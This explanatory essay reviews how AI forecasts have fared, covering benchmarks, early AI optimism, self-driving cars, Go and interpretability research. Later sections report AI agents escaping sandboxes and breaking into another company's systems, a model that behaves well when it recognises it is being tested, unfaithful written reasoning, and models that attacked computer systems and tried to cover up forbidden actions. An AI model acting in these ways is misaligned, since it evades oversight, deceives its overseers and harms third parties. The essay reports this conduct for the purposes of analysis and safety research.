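The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI, and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that some of the overestimated measures are good indicators of AI progress. For example, the questions about computing power included the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

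The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 70% of them beat a method that treats every possible result as equally likely, and their average score was well below the usual score on Metaculus. Prieto found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. He couldn't test longer periods, so this is weak evidence about forecasts twenty years ahead.

### The forecasts that were too slow

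The clearest underestimates of recent progress come from 2021. The company Hypermind ran a forecasting contest on two benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The contestants were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The best model scored 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who organised the contest, had expected even slower progress than the contestants.

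"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" was also cautious. It said that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued.

Forecasters improved after this shock, at least on benchmarks. In mid-2022 Steinhardt forecast the scores for the following summer, and the results fell near the middle of his expected range. Near the end of 2024, a group of 421 people, many early in their AI careers, made forecasts about 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but much too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on the revenue of three leading AI companies.

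| What people forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 2021 | 57% | 68% |
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 2021 | 13% | 50% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | About a year before | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | About a year before | 60% | 72.6% |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | About a year before | 40% | 40.7% |
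| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | About a year before | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | About a year before | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Proving theorems fit for a top journal | 2016 | 2066 | 2026 at the latest |
| Proving theorems fit for a top journal | 2022 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

The largest errors, measured in years, are about mathematics. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought people could predict progress that depends on steady work ("grind") fairly well, but not progress that depends on a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In the 2023 survey, solving one of these problems was among only six tasks out of 39 that researchers thought would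 probably take AI more than ten years. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis three years later.

Forecasts of investment were also too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. Both groups expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 before the tournament ended, and its chief executive later said that training it cost more than $100 million.

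Progress has also continued to surprise people in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May, when the record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

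### A low score is not a forecast

Scores on new benchmarks can rise fast. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, although people could solve every environment. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

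These figures show how fast AI is improving, but on their own they don't show that anyone underestimated it. A score of 1% measures what models could do that month, and it becomes part of a forecast only when somebody predicts how long scores will stay low. New benchmarks usually start with low scores whatever anyone expects, because designers want tests that current models fail. In the 2025 forecasts, people started from a FrontierMath score of 2%, or 24% after a new OpenAI model arrived, and correctly predicted a very fast rise to about 40%.

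Some recent forecasts have been too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over most AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year's predicted progress would take about eighteen months. Company leaders have been bolder. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's forecast that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. With a year left, this looks much less absurd than Simon's forecast did in 1979, but it has not come true yet, and "almost all things" would include a great deal of physical work.

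### What fell early and what fell late?

Planned Obsolescence found that AI reached the 2016 survey's milestones in language and programming sooner than researchers had expected, but reached those in games and robotics later. For instance, the median researcher had expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but no robot could do so in 2023.

Michie wrote in 1973 that sending a machine to the tobacconist's and back would be much harder than sending one to the moon. A spacecraft's computer deals with a world simple enough to describe in a few equations, but on the way to the shop the stairs may be blocked or the front door locked. Walking there feels easy to us only because we have practised such things all our lives.

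The tasks that AI managed earlier than forecast mostly involve text or code, with plenty of examples to learn from and answers that are quick to check. This fits the large underestimates of AI progress in mathematics, where a computer can now check many proofs. But the explanation came after the fact, and games are an exception, even though a computer can play them millions of times and score every result.

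Differences in effort may be part of the explanation. Grace and colleagues asked when a leading laboratory could do a task within a year if it chose to, whereas Alexander could check only what somebody had done. Perhaps a laboratory could have beaten the best Angry Birds players years ago but chose to work on other things. By contrast, companies put a lot of work into raising their scores on well-known benchmarks.

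Researchers were poor at predicting which milestones AI would reach first. In the 2022 survey, they expected Angry Birds to come first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

The forecasts also differed in what counted as success. Most of those that proved too pessimistic were about an average score on a fixed set of questions, or about doing something once. The most overoptimistic were about machines that would work on whatever people gave them, such as any cup on a cluttered desk or any Russian article. A laundry robot that ruins one shirt in twenty is not much use, whereas an AI needs only one correct proof to settle a theorem, even after a thousand failed attempts.

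## What hid the difficulty from the people making the forecasts?

Papert, McCarthy and Lenat understood their problems better than almost anyone, yet they underestimated by decades how long those problems would take to solve. Critics and colleagues have offered at least six explanations. Each sounds convincing after a forecast has failed, so it is worth checking whether the same warning sign was also present in problems that computers later solved. If it was, it would not have helped a forecaster much.

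### The monkey and the moon

The earliest explanation is the first-step fallacy, Bar-Hillel's charge that translation researchers had read too much into their early successes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI's claims from 1965 and was still making this argument in 2012, applied it to the whole field. He said researchers believed they had been "inching along a continuum" that ended in AI, so they counted any improvement in their programs as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon (cited in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

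The 1954 translation demonstration fits this explanation best, because the next researchers soon discarded its codes. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* describes a milder version of the mistake, in which researchers expect steady progress when they should expect each further gain to take more effort.

But some first steps do lead to further progress. Mitchell lists three systems that people hailed as steps towards general AI: Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997; Watson, IBM's question-answering system; and OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2021 all three looked like examples of the same fallacy. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess, and IBM eventually sold off much of the medical business it had built around Watson. GPT-3, however, belongs to the line of language models that now write software and prove theorems.

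### Dreyfus against Papert

Dreyfus claimed that AI had stagnated after its early successes, and that some kinds of intelligence were beyond any digital computer. The most detailed reply was Papert's bad-tempered memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert had already arranged for him to play a new program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost.

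The memo's better arguments are about evidence. Dreyfus had complained that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the team had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easy to program, had cut the time tenfold while Dreyfus's article was in press, and could cut it to a fraction of a second with slightly different equipment. Dreyfus had mistaken a problem with a known remedy for a fundamental one. Papert also accused him of the "unthinkable fallacy", assuming that no method exists because one can't think of any. Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake about the universal encyclopaedia.

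Papert distinguished four kinds of barriers to building an intelligent robot: things no finite machine can do, gaps in current theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. He thought money and people mattered most, because an intelligent system would need a great deal of knowledge and so would have to be large. He made fun of the "romantic" researchers who hoped intelligence would emerge from machines that were "randomly connected, self-organizing, capable of growth or merely unintelligible".

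That is a fair description of a modern neural network, which starts with random weights, organises itself in training and is very hard to interpret. So the romantics guessed better about the method, while Papert was right that the system would have to be large. Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could ever do, but in 1968 his pessimism would have led to better forecasts for the next twenty years than Papert's confidence.

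### What people do without trying

Minsky's explanation was that "easy things are hard". People see, walk and talk without noticing any effort, so they assume these abilities are simple. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined our sensing and movement for a billion years, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top.

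Papert's plan for August 1966 is the clearest case of a task seeming easy because people do it easily. The plan moved from recognising bricks to recognising cups, which seemed a reasonable next step because anyone can recognise a cup. By 1968 Papert was warning people not to trust introspection, and remarked that his view of the sky "contains no sign of the discrete mosaic of my retina".

Moravec's paradox has a mixed record as a guide to which tasks machines will learn next. In 2021 Mitchell named three things that people do without much thought but had proved hardest for machines: making sense of a scene, holding a conversation, and walking down a crowded pavement. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and conversation soon no longer belonged on the list. She also counted translation among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, although it had taken sixty years.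 People tend to decide which tasks are "easy for machines" after machines have learned to do them. The paradox is a good reason to reject the argument "a child can do it, so it must be simple", but forecasters can't use it to estimate how long a task will take.

### Demonstrations that suit the method

A demonstration can also mislead a forecaster when its makers choose examples that suit their method, as Garvin did in 1954.

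The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar complaint about today's humanoid robots in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). He points out that the makers' videos show robots handling objects on their own, but that in every live demonstration of this a person is controlling the robot remotely. Brooks has sold thousands of robots of a rival design, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone at a live demonstration can easily check whether a person is controlling the robot.

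A method first shown under flattering conditions can still succeed under harder ones. Papert compared MIT's chess program to Kitty Hawk, as Dostert had done with his translation program. The Wright brothers had gone to Kitty Hawk for its steady wind and soft sand, and their first flight lasted twelve seconds, yet aeroplanes were crossing the Atlantic sixteen years later. The comparison turned out to be right for chess but not for translation. A forecaster needs to know which difficulties the conditions removed, and whether anybody has a plan for dealing with them. Garvin's team had no plan beyond hoping that somebody would write the missing rules.

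### Parts that depend on one another

Researchers often hoped to divide a problem into pieces, solve each separately and join the results. In their history of the field, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace this school of AI to a "rationalist, reductionist tradition" in philosophy. The approach failed most clearly in vision, because finding an object's edges and identifying the object turned out to depend on each other.

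Dreyfus thought that this sort of dependence was fatal for translation. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context is made of other words whose meanings are also undecided, so a program would go round in a circle. Papert replied with two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither equation alone gives *x* or *y*, but nobody thinks the pair is impossible to solve. Adding them gives 2x = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1.

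Papert was right that the circle is no barrier in principle. The trouble is the amount of computation needed to solve for everything at once. If each of twenty words has three possible meanings, a program that can settle them one at a time has 60 options to consider. If every word depends on all the others, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Papert acknowledged that mathematicians knew little about how to handle many variables that depend on one another.

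Dividing a problem into parts sometimes works. Chess programmers wrote separate routines to list the plausible moves, look ahead and judge the resulting positions. They could improve each routine without rewriting the others, and this approach eventually produced a program that beat the world champion.

### How much is left?

Papert asked Dreyfus how he measured progress, and how much progress would prove him wrong. These were good questions, but the optimists couldn't answer them either. Nobody in 1966 could say how much of the work of recognising a cup was done once a program could recognise a brick. Lenat did estimate the size of the common-sense problem, but his number was far too low.

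The names that researchers choose can make a goal look closer than it is. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. Mitchell makes a similar point about tests. By 2021 programs had outscored people on a test of "reading comprehension", but they could do well on many such tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without having the skill the test was named after.

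A first step is good evidence of how hard the rest will be when the remaining steps can be listed and measured. When biologists started the Human Genome Project in 1990, they knew they had to read about three billion letters of DNA, and they could work out the cost per letter as they went. They finished about 92% by 2003, two years ahead of schedule. The last 8% took until 2022 because it was mostly long repetitive stretches that the earlier methods couldn't piece together. So even a complete list of steps helps predict the difficulty only as far as the remaining steps resemble the finished ones, and people usually do the easiest steps first.

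Without a good measure of progress, forecasters can also miss how close success is. Nobody had a good way to measure how far AI was from holding a conversation, and most people were surprised by how soon it could.

### Machines that were too small

Some of the ideas behind today's AI were available long before they worked. Brooks dates the type of network that later transformed computer vision to 1979, and the main method of training it to no later than about 1982. They took thirty more years to beat the alternatives. Mitchell credits the change to huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

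A rough calculation shows how far away this was in 1966. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train, which two graphics chips completed in less than a week. The IBM 7094, a large computer of Papert's day, did roughly 100,000 operations a second and would have needed about 160,000 years. Even if Papert had been given the complete design in 1966, he would have lacked the computing power and the labelled photographs to train the network.

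In 1968 Papert criticised Dreyfus for drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. The graphics chips of 2012 were about ten million times as fast as the IBM 7094. Papert knew that his computers were small, but he could not have known how large they needed to be.

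Unlike the others, this explanation can also account for forecasts that expect too little progress. A problem that needs more computing power and data, rather than a new idea, may go unsolved for decades and then be solved within a few years.

### Self-driving cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. Someone still had to stay alert for the whole trip to steer the other 2%, though the high percentage could make the job look nearly done.

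Promises with specific dates became common about twenty years later. Mitchell quotes a 2015 Guardian headline, "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver", and a 2016 Business Insider headline that promised 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving within a year. None of this happened. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, where the streets are wide and it rarely rains.

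The main obstacle was the long tail, the many rare situations that together decide whether a system is dependable. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event on the road, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and each kind turns up once in 10 million miles. A car will meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, a company will have seen about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if its engineers make the cars handle all of those perfectly, the cars will still meet an unfamiliar event about every 1,100 miles, almost as often as before.

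Proving that the cars are safe takes even longer. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. By the rule of three, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, led at first. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. Brooks recounts that General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. Waymo has led since then. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company provides more than half a million rides a week. It operates in roughly 13 to 15 areas, depending on the count. By its own figures, Waymo has had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer of MIT cautions that its software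 has kept changing, so the older miles may be a poor guide to the safety of today's cars. California's data also look good, though. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates 6 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, counting even the slightest contact, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

Rare situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In December 2025 a power cut turned off the traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a person at a control centre to confirm. This works when one signal fails, but that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

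Waymo has found roadworks on freeways harder to handle. It halted freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the recall that followed. The company made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near San Francisco. Six days later California banned Waymo from freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. Nobody was hurt in the recent incidents.

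Waymo can have a better average record than human drivers and still be a hazard in a particular place. When a person misreads a row of traffic cones, the mistake affects one car, but Waymo's cars share their software, so they may all make the same mistake in the same situation.

The cars also still need human help. Waymo's remote staff helped 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about four times per hundred rides or once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Brooks thinks this rate will decide whether the business makes money. He also notes that "self-driving car" used to mean a private car that could take its owner anywhere without human help, even remote help, and now means a taxi service. The forecasts for 2020 were several years too early by the present meaning, and further off by the meaning people had in mind when they made them.

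### Why Go fell

Forecasters had several reasons to be pessimistic about the board game Go. Dreyfus put Go and chess in a class of problems where significant progress would need a completely different sort of computer. Go also has far more legal moves per turn than chess or checkers. Papert took 7 as typical for checkers and 30 for chess, and the usual figure for Go is about 250. Looking six moves ahead therefore means examining about 118,000 sequences in checkers, 729 million in chess and 240 trillion in Go. Strong players often can't explain why a move is good, so nobody could write their knowledge down as rules. The computer victory over the world chess champion in 1997 was little evidence about Go, since the best Go programs of the time still lost to good amateurs.

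In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a program would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top professional. Two years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves, so it could ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position, and another to estimate who was winning, so it didn't have to play each line to the end. It learned from records of human games and then from millions of games against itself.

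Go differed from vision and translation in ways that a forecaster could have noticed beforehand. Programmers could measure their progress by playing their programs against ranked opponents. A demonstration match against a champion also tested the whole task. And a Go program could generate as much practice as it needed by playing itself, whereas a translation program can't get the practice it needs from its own output.

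Go programs that won matches still weren't fully dependable. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a program stronger than AlphaGo in 14 games out of 15. He used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training a second program to look for weaknesses in the first. The strategy was to slowly surround a group of stones, which a decent human player would have noticed.

### Which signs could people have seen?

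Bar-Hillel described the first-step fallacy in 1960, so later forecasters had no excuse for missing it. Anyone could have asked what a demonstration left out, or how its makers measured the work that remained. Papert noticed in 1966 that two of his goals were inseparable, but he didn't realise how far the problem extended. Researchers learned only after years of failure how much hidden effort everyday skills involve and how much computing power was needed.

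A forecaster who noticed several of these signs should mainly have become less certain, and allowed for both a much later date and a sudden success. The signs would not have revealed the right date, because each one also accompanied at least one problem that people went on to solve, sometimes quickly.

| Cause | Vision | Translation | Common sense | Self-driving cars | Solved despite the same sign | Visible in advance? |
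|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from a first success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Language models after GPT-3 | Yes, from 1960 |
| Judging a skill easy because people do it without effort | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Conversation | Only in hindsight at first |
| Demonstrations that suit the method | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Powered flight | Yes |
| Assuming that the parts are independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Chess | Partly |
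| No measure of the distance left | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Conversation | Yes |
| Too little data and computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for rare situations | Go | Mostly in hindsight |

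## What has been forecast for interpretability, and how have the forecasts done?

Few people have made interpretability forecasts clear enough to check. The main ones are Amodei, the researchers who answered the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, and Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who has argued in a series of posts that the field struggles to produce useful tools.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 |
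|---|---|---|---|
| Users will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices (only 20% of researchers thought this more likely than not) | 2023 | 2028 | Not true yet |
| Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders will include each of ten things (Casper, 5% to 99% each) | May 2024 | The next paper | Three of the ten |
| Interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" (Amodei, as a goal) | April 2025 | Start or end of 2027 | Not met yet |
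| A dependable "MRI for AI" (Amodei, as a bet) | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Too early to say |

Four forecasts are too few to show whether people expect too much of interpretability. But several leading researchers have also changed their plans since 2025, and their reasons are some evidence of what they had expected.

### Amodei's goal and Amodei's bet

Anthropic set "by 2027" as a goal, and companies often set goals they may miss. Amodei was more confident about a longer period, saying he would "bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

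His evidence was mainly the speed of recent progress. In the previous year, researchers had learned to trace a model's steps and identify millions of concepts inside it. They had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

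Amodei acknowledged how much was missing. If a model contains a billion concepts, 30 million is only 3% of them. Researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions. The exercise was encouraging, but the fault had been planted, and the tools substantially helped only some of the successful teams.

It is hard to say what would count as meeting the 2027 goal, because "reliably detects most problems" has more than one meaning. Suppose a model can go wrong in 20 ways. The phrase could describe a tool that always detects 11 of them and never detects the other nine, or a tool that detects each of the 20 about 60% of the time. The first tool would never detect deception if deception were among the nine, and the second would miss it about 40% of the time.

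The date is ambiguous too. "By 2027" usually means before the year begins, which would leave Anthropic less than a month, but Amodei may have meant the end of the year. Anthropic has not yet reached the goal. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the interpretability team's latest plans, reports that Anthropic considers its current methods for monitoring a model's internal activity too unreliable to be a main safeguard. These methods can already catch some problems that other monitoring misses.

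Not every company routinely uses interpretability to investigate accidents yet, either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "interpretability" or "activation". The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so nobody knows whether looking inside it would have helped.

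Anthropic has set other safety goals that are much easier to grade. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes one from February 2026, which was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bounty programme combined. Anthropic explained which safeguards it would test and how it would judge the result, and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It completed the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Amodei's essay has no such test for the interpretability goal, so people could still disagree in 2028 about whether Anthropic met it.

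His longer-term forecast is a little clearer. He described the MRI as a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He expected companies to make such scans a key part of how they test and deploy their most capable models. A clean scan would then be a reason to deploy a model, so the scan would have to be good enough to support a safety argument.

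Amodei's forecasts are also in tension with each other. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If it did, and the MRI took until 2030 to 2035, the MRI would come three to nine years after the systems it was most needed for. Amodei hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability, but even the full lead would be shorter than the smallest gap of three years.

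### Will users know the true reasons?

Grace and colleagues asked whether users of the leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's particular choice. They defined this as the system correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand.

The sceptical majority looks right so far, although the question will stay open for more than another year. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which most did not do in 2023, but what they write is not always the real reason for the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave an example in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers asked a model whether magnesium or aluminium has the bigger atomic number, then asked again with the two names swapped. Sometimes the answers contradicted each other. The model's written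 reasoning supported each answer with selected facts and left out the order of the names, which had caused the contradiction.

Newer models may be making this problem worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that read a model's internal activity may give users some help in 2028, but for now they are mostly for specialists.

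### Casper's predictions

In May 2024, Casper gave probabilities for ten things that might be in Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper contained the three easy ones, such as examples that look convincing to a reader (99%), but none of the seven that were harder and more useful. Those seven included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was represented in the autoencoder's training data (25%), and doing the same for a new fault that wasn't represented there (5%).

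To grade the paper, Casper added 1 − *p* for each thing it did and subtracted *p* for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was the forecast probability. The score therefore equals the actual number of successes minus the expected number. The ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so the score was 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had under-delivered and that people had somewhat overhyped it.

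The negative score is weak evidence of that. If the seven harder results were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave a one-in-three chance that none of them would happen:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33

The paper did a little worse on average than Casper expected, but not by a surprising amount. His predictions were good, since he gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in all ten.

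Later that year Casper, by then more hopeful, published eight new predictions about the next such paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gave the highest probability, 60%, to researchers finding and fixing a harmful behaviour about as well as they could with ordinary retraining. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that if his team achieved any one of the eight, it would probably publish that alone, so whether the predictions came true would depend on what a team counted as a paper. Shah recommended predicting what would happen by a particular date instead.

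Nanda had already posted a question on a forecasting market about whether anyone would, within a year, successfully use sparse autoencoders or a similar method on a practical task and beat the standard alternatives. The market probability was 63%, which Casper thought was too low.

Such a question is a better test of whether a tool has any use than of whether it is reliable, because a single success would be enough for a "yes" even if the tool failed at everything else. The tools' record turned out to be similarly mixed. Sparse autoencoders helped researchers discover things they hadn't been looking for, such as a goal someone had hidden in a model, but gave disappointing results on several tasks where researchers knew in advance what they wanted to find.

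### Nanda's change of mind

Some optimistic forecasts for interpretability gave no date. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described what Anthropic's team hoped would become possible if it could first overcome superposition. Nanda used to hope that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but in the interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said that this hadn't worked out. He could not see researchers understanding enough of a model's messy details to give the kind of guarantee some people want.

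The interview's summary describes his change of view as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He lowered his estimate of how much interpretability could achieve at best, but raised his estimate of the chance that it would be useful. He had never thought complete success likely, so his change of mind doesn't mean that a confident forecast failed.

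He is cautious partly because exciting results often have a second explanation. A well-known paper from David Bau's group described editing a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced one fact with another. Later work suggested that such an edit can leave the old fact in place and overpower it with the new one. If a user says "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer "Rome". The paper was right that the model's knowledge had a rich structure, but anyone who used the same method to delete dangerous knowledge might only have hidden it.

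Earlier in 2025, Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* had disputed the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. Nanda thought interpretability could help "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). He also doubted that any other current line of research would provide highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system, so he wanted developers to combine several imperfect methods.

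### Google DeepMind turns pragmatic

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on particular safety problems. People now call the old aim ambitious interpretability and the new one pragmatic interpretability.

Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour. The rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activity that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had repaired a broken safety test without fully understanding how the model worked.

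Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons for changing course. They saw real progress in the field, but a nearly complete account of a model still felt "far out of reach". They thought AI with human-level general abilities might arrive fairly soon, so they favoured work that would produce useful results quickly. They also believed most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as that of agents carrying out long tasks in complicated environments.

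Their experience with sparse autoencoders had made them doubt how they measured progress. They spent much of 2024 on these tools, and for a long time judged them by how accurately the tools could rebuild a model's activity from a few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough, or how far a better score meant a more useful tool. In the first six months they learned little about whether the method could give an interpretable account of whatever activity they fed it.

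The researchers learned more from a failed prediction. They had expected a probe built on a sparse autoencoder's features to work better in unfamiliar situations than an ordinary probe, because the features would correspond to cleaner concepts, but it mostly didn't. They now recommend choosing a practical task at the start, trying the simplest methods first, and limiting undirected exploration to a few weeks.

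They wrote that they couldn't rule out reaching complete understanding with more time and investment, and that some of the field should keep trying.

Some readers thought Nanda and colleagues had given up too much. One commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and certainly would not have chosen their research by asking what would be useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right, because a field can benefit from rare breakthroughs that few of its members should expect to make. Nanda and colleagues partly agreed with the criticism, but thought curiosity-driven research was already overrepresented because researchers enjoy it.

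A long-standing sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The sceptic deserves some credit for taking this position early, but the omission is a weak forecast because it gives no date and doesn't distinguish a field that will achieve little from one that will achieve useful things slowly.

### Anthropic follows a year later

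On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had made a comparable change. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also continuing some basic research into how models think and how they apply what they have learned to new situations.

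Lindsey explains that safety staff increasingly need interpretability now, to understand misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. One reason is that staff may soon learn less from reading what models write, as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that Claude and other models have done harm by attacking real people's computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. People investigating these cases want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its own account may be unreliable.

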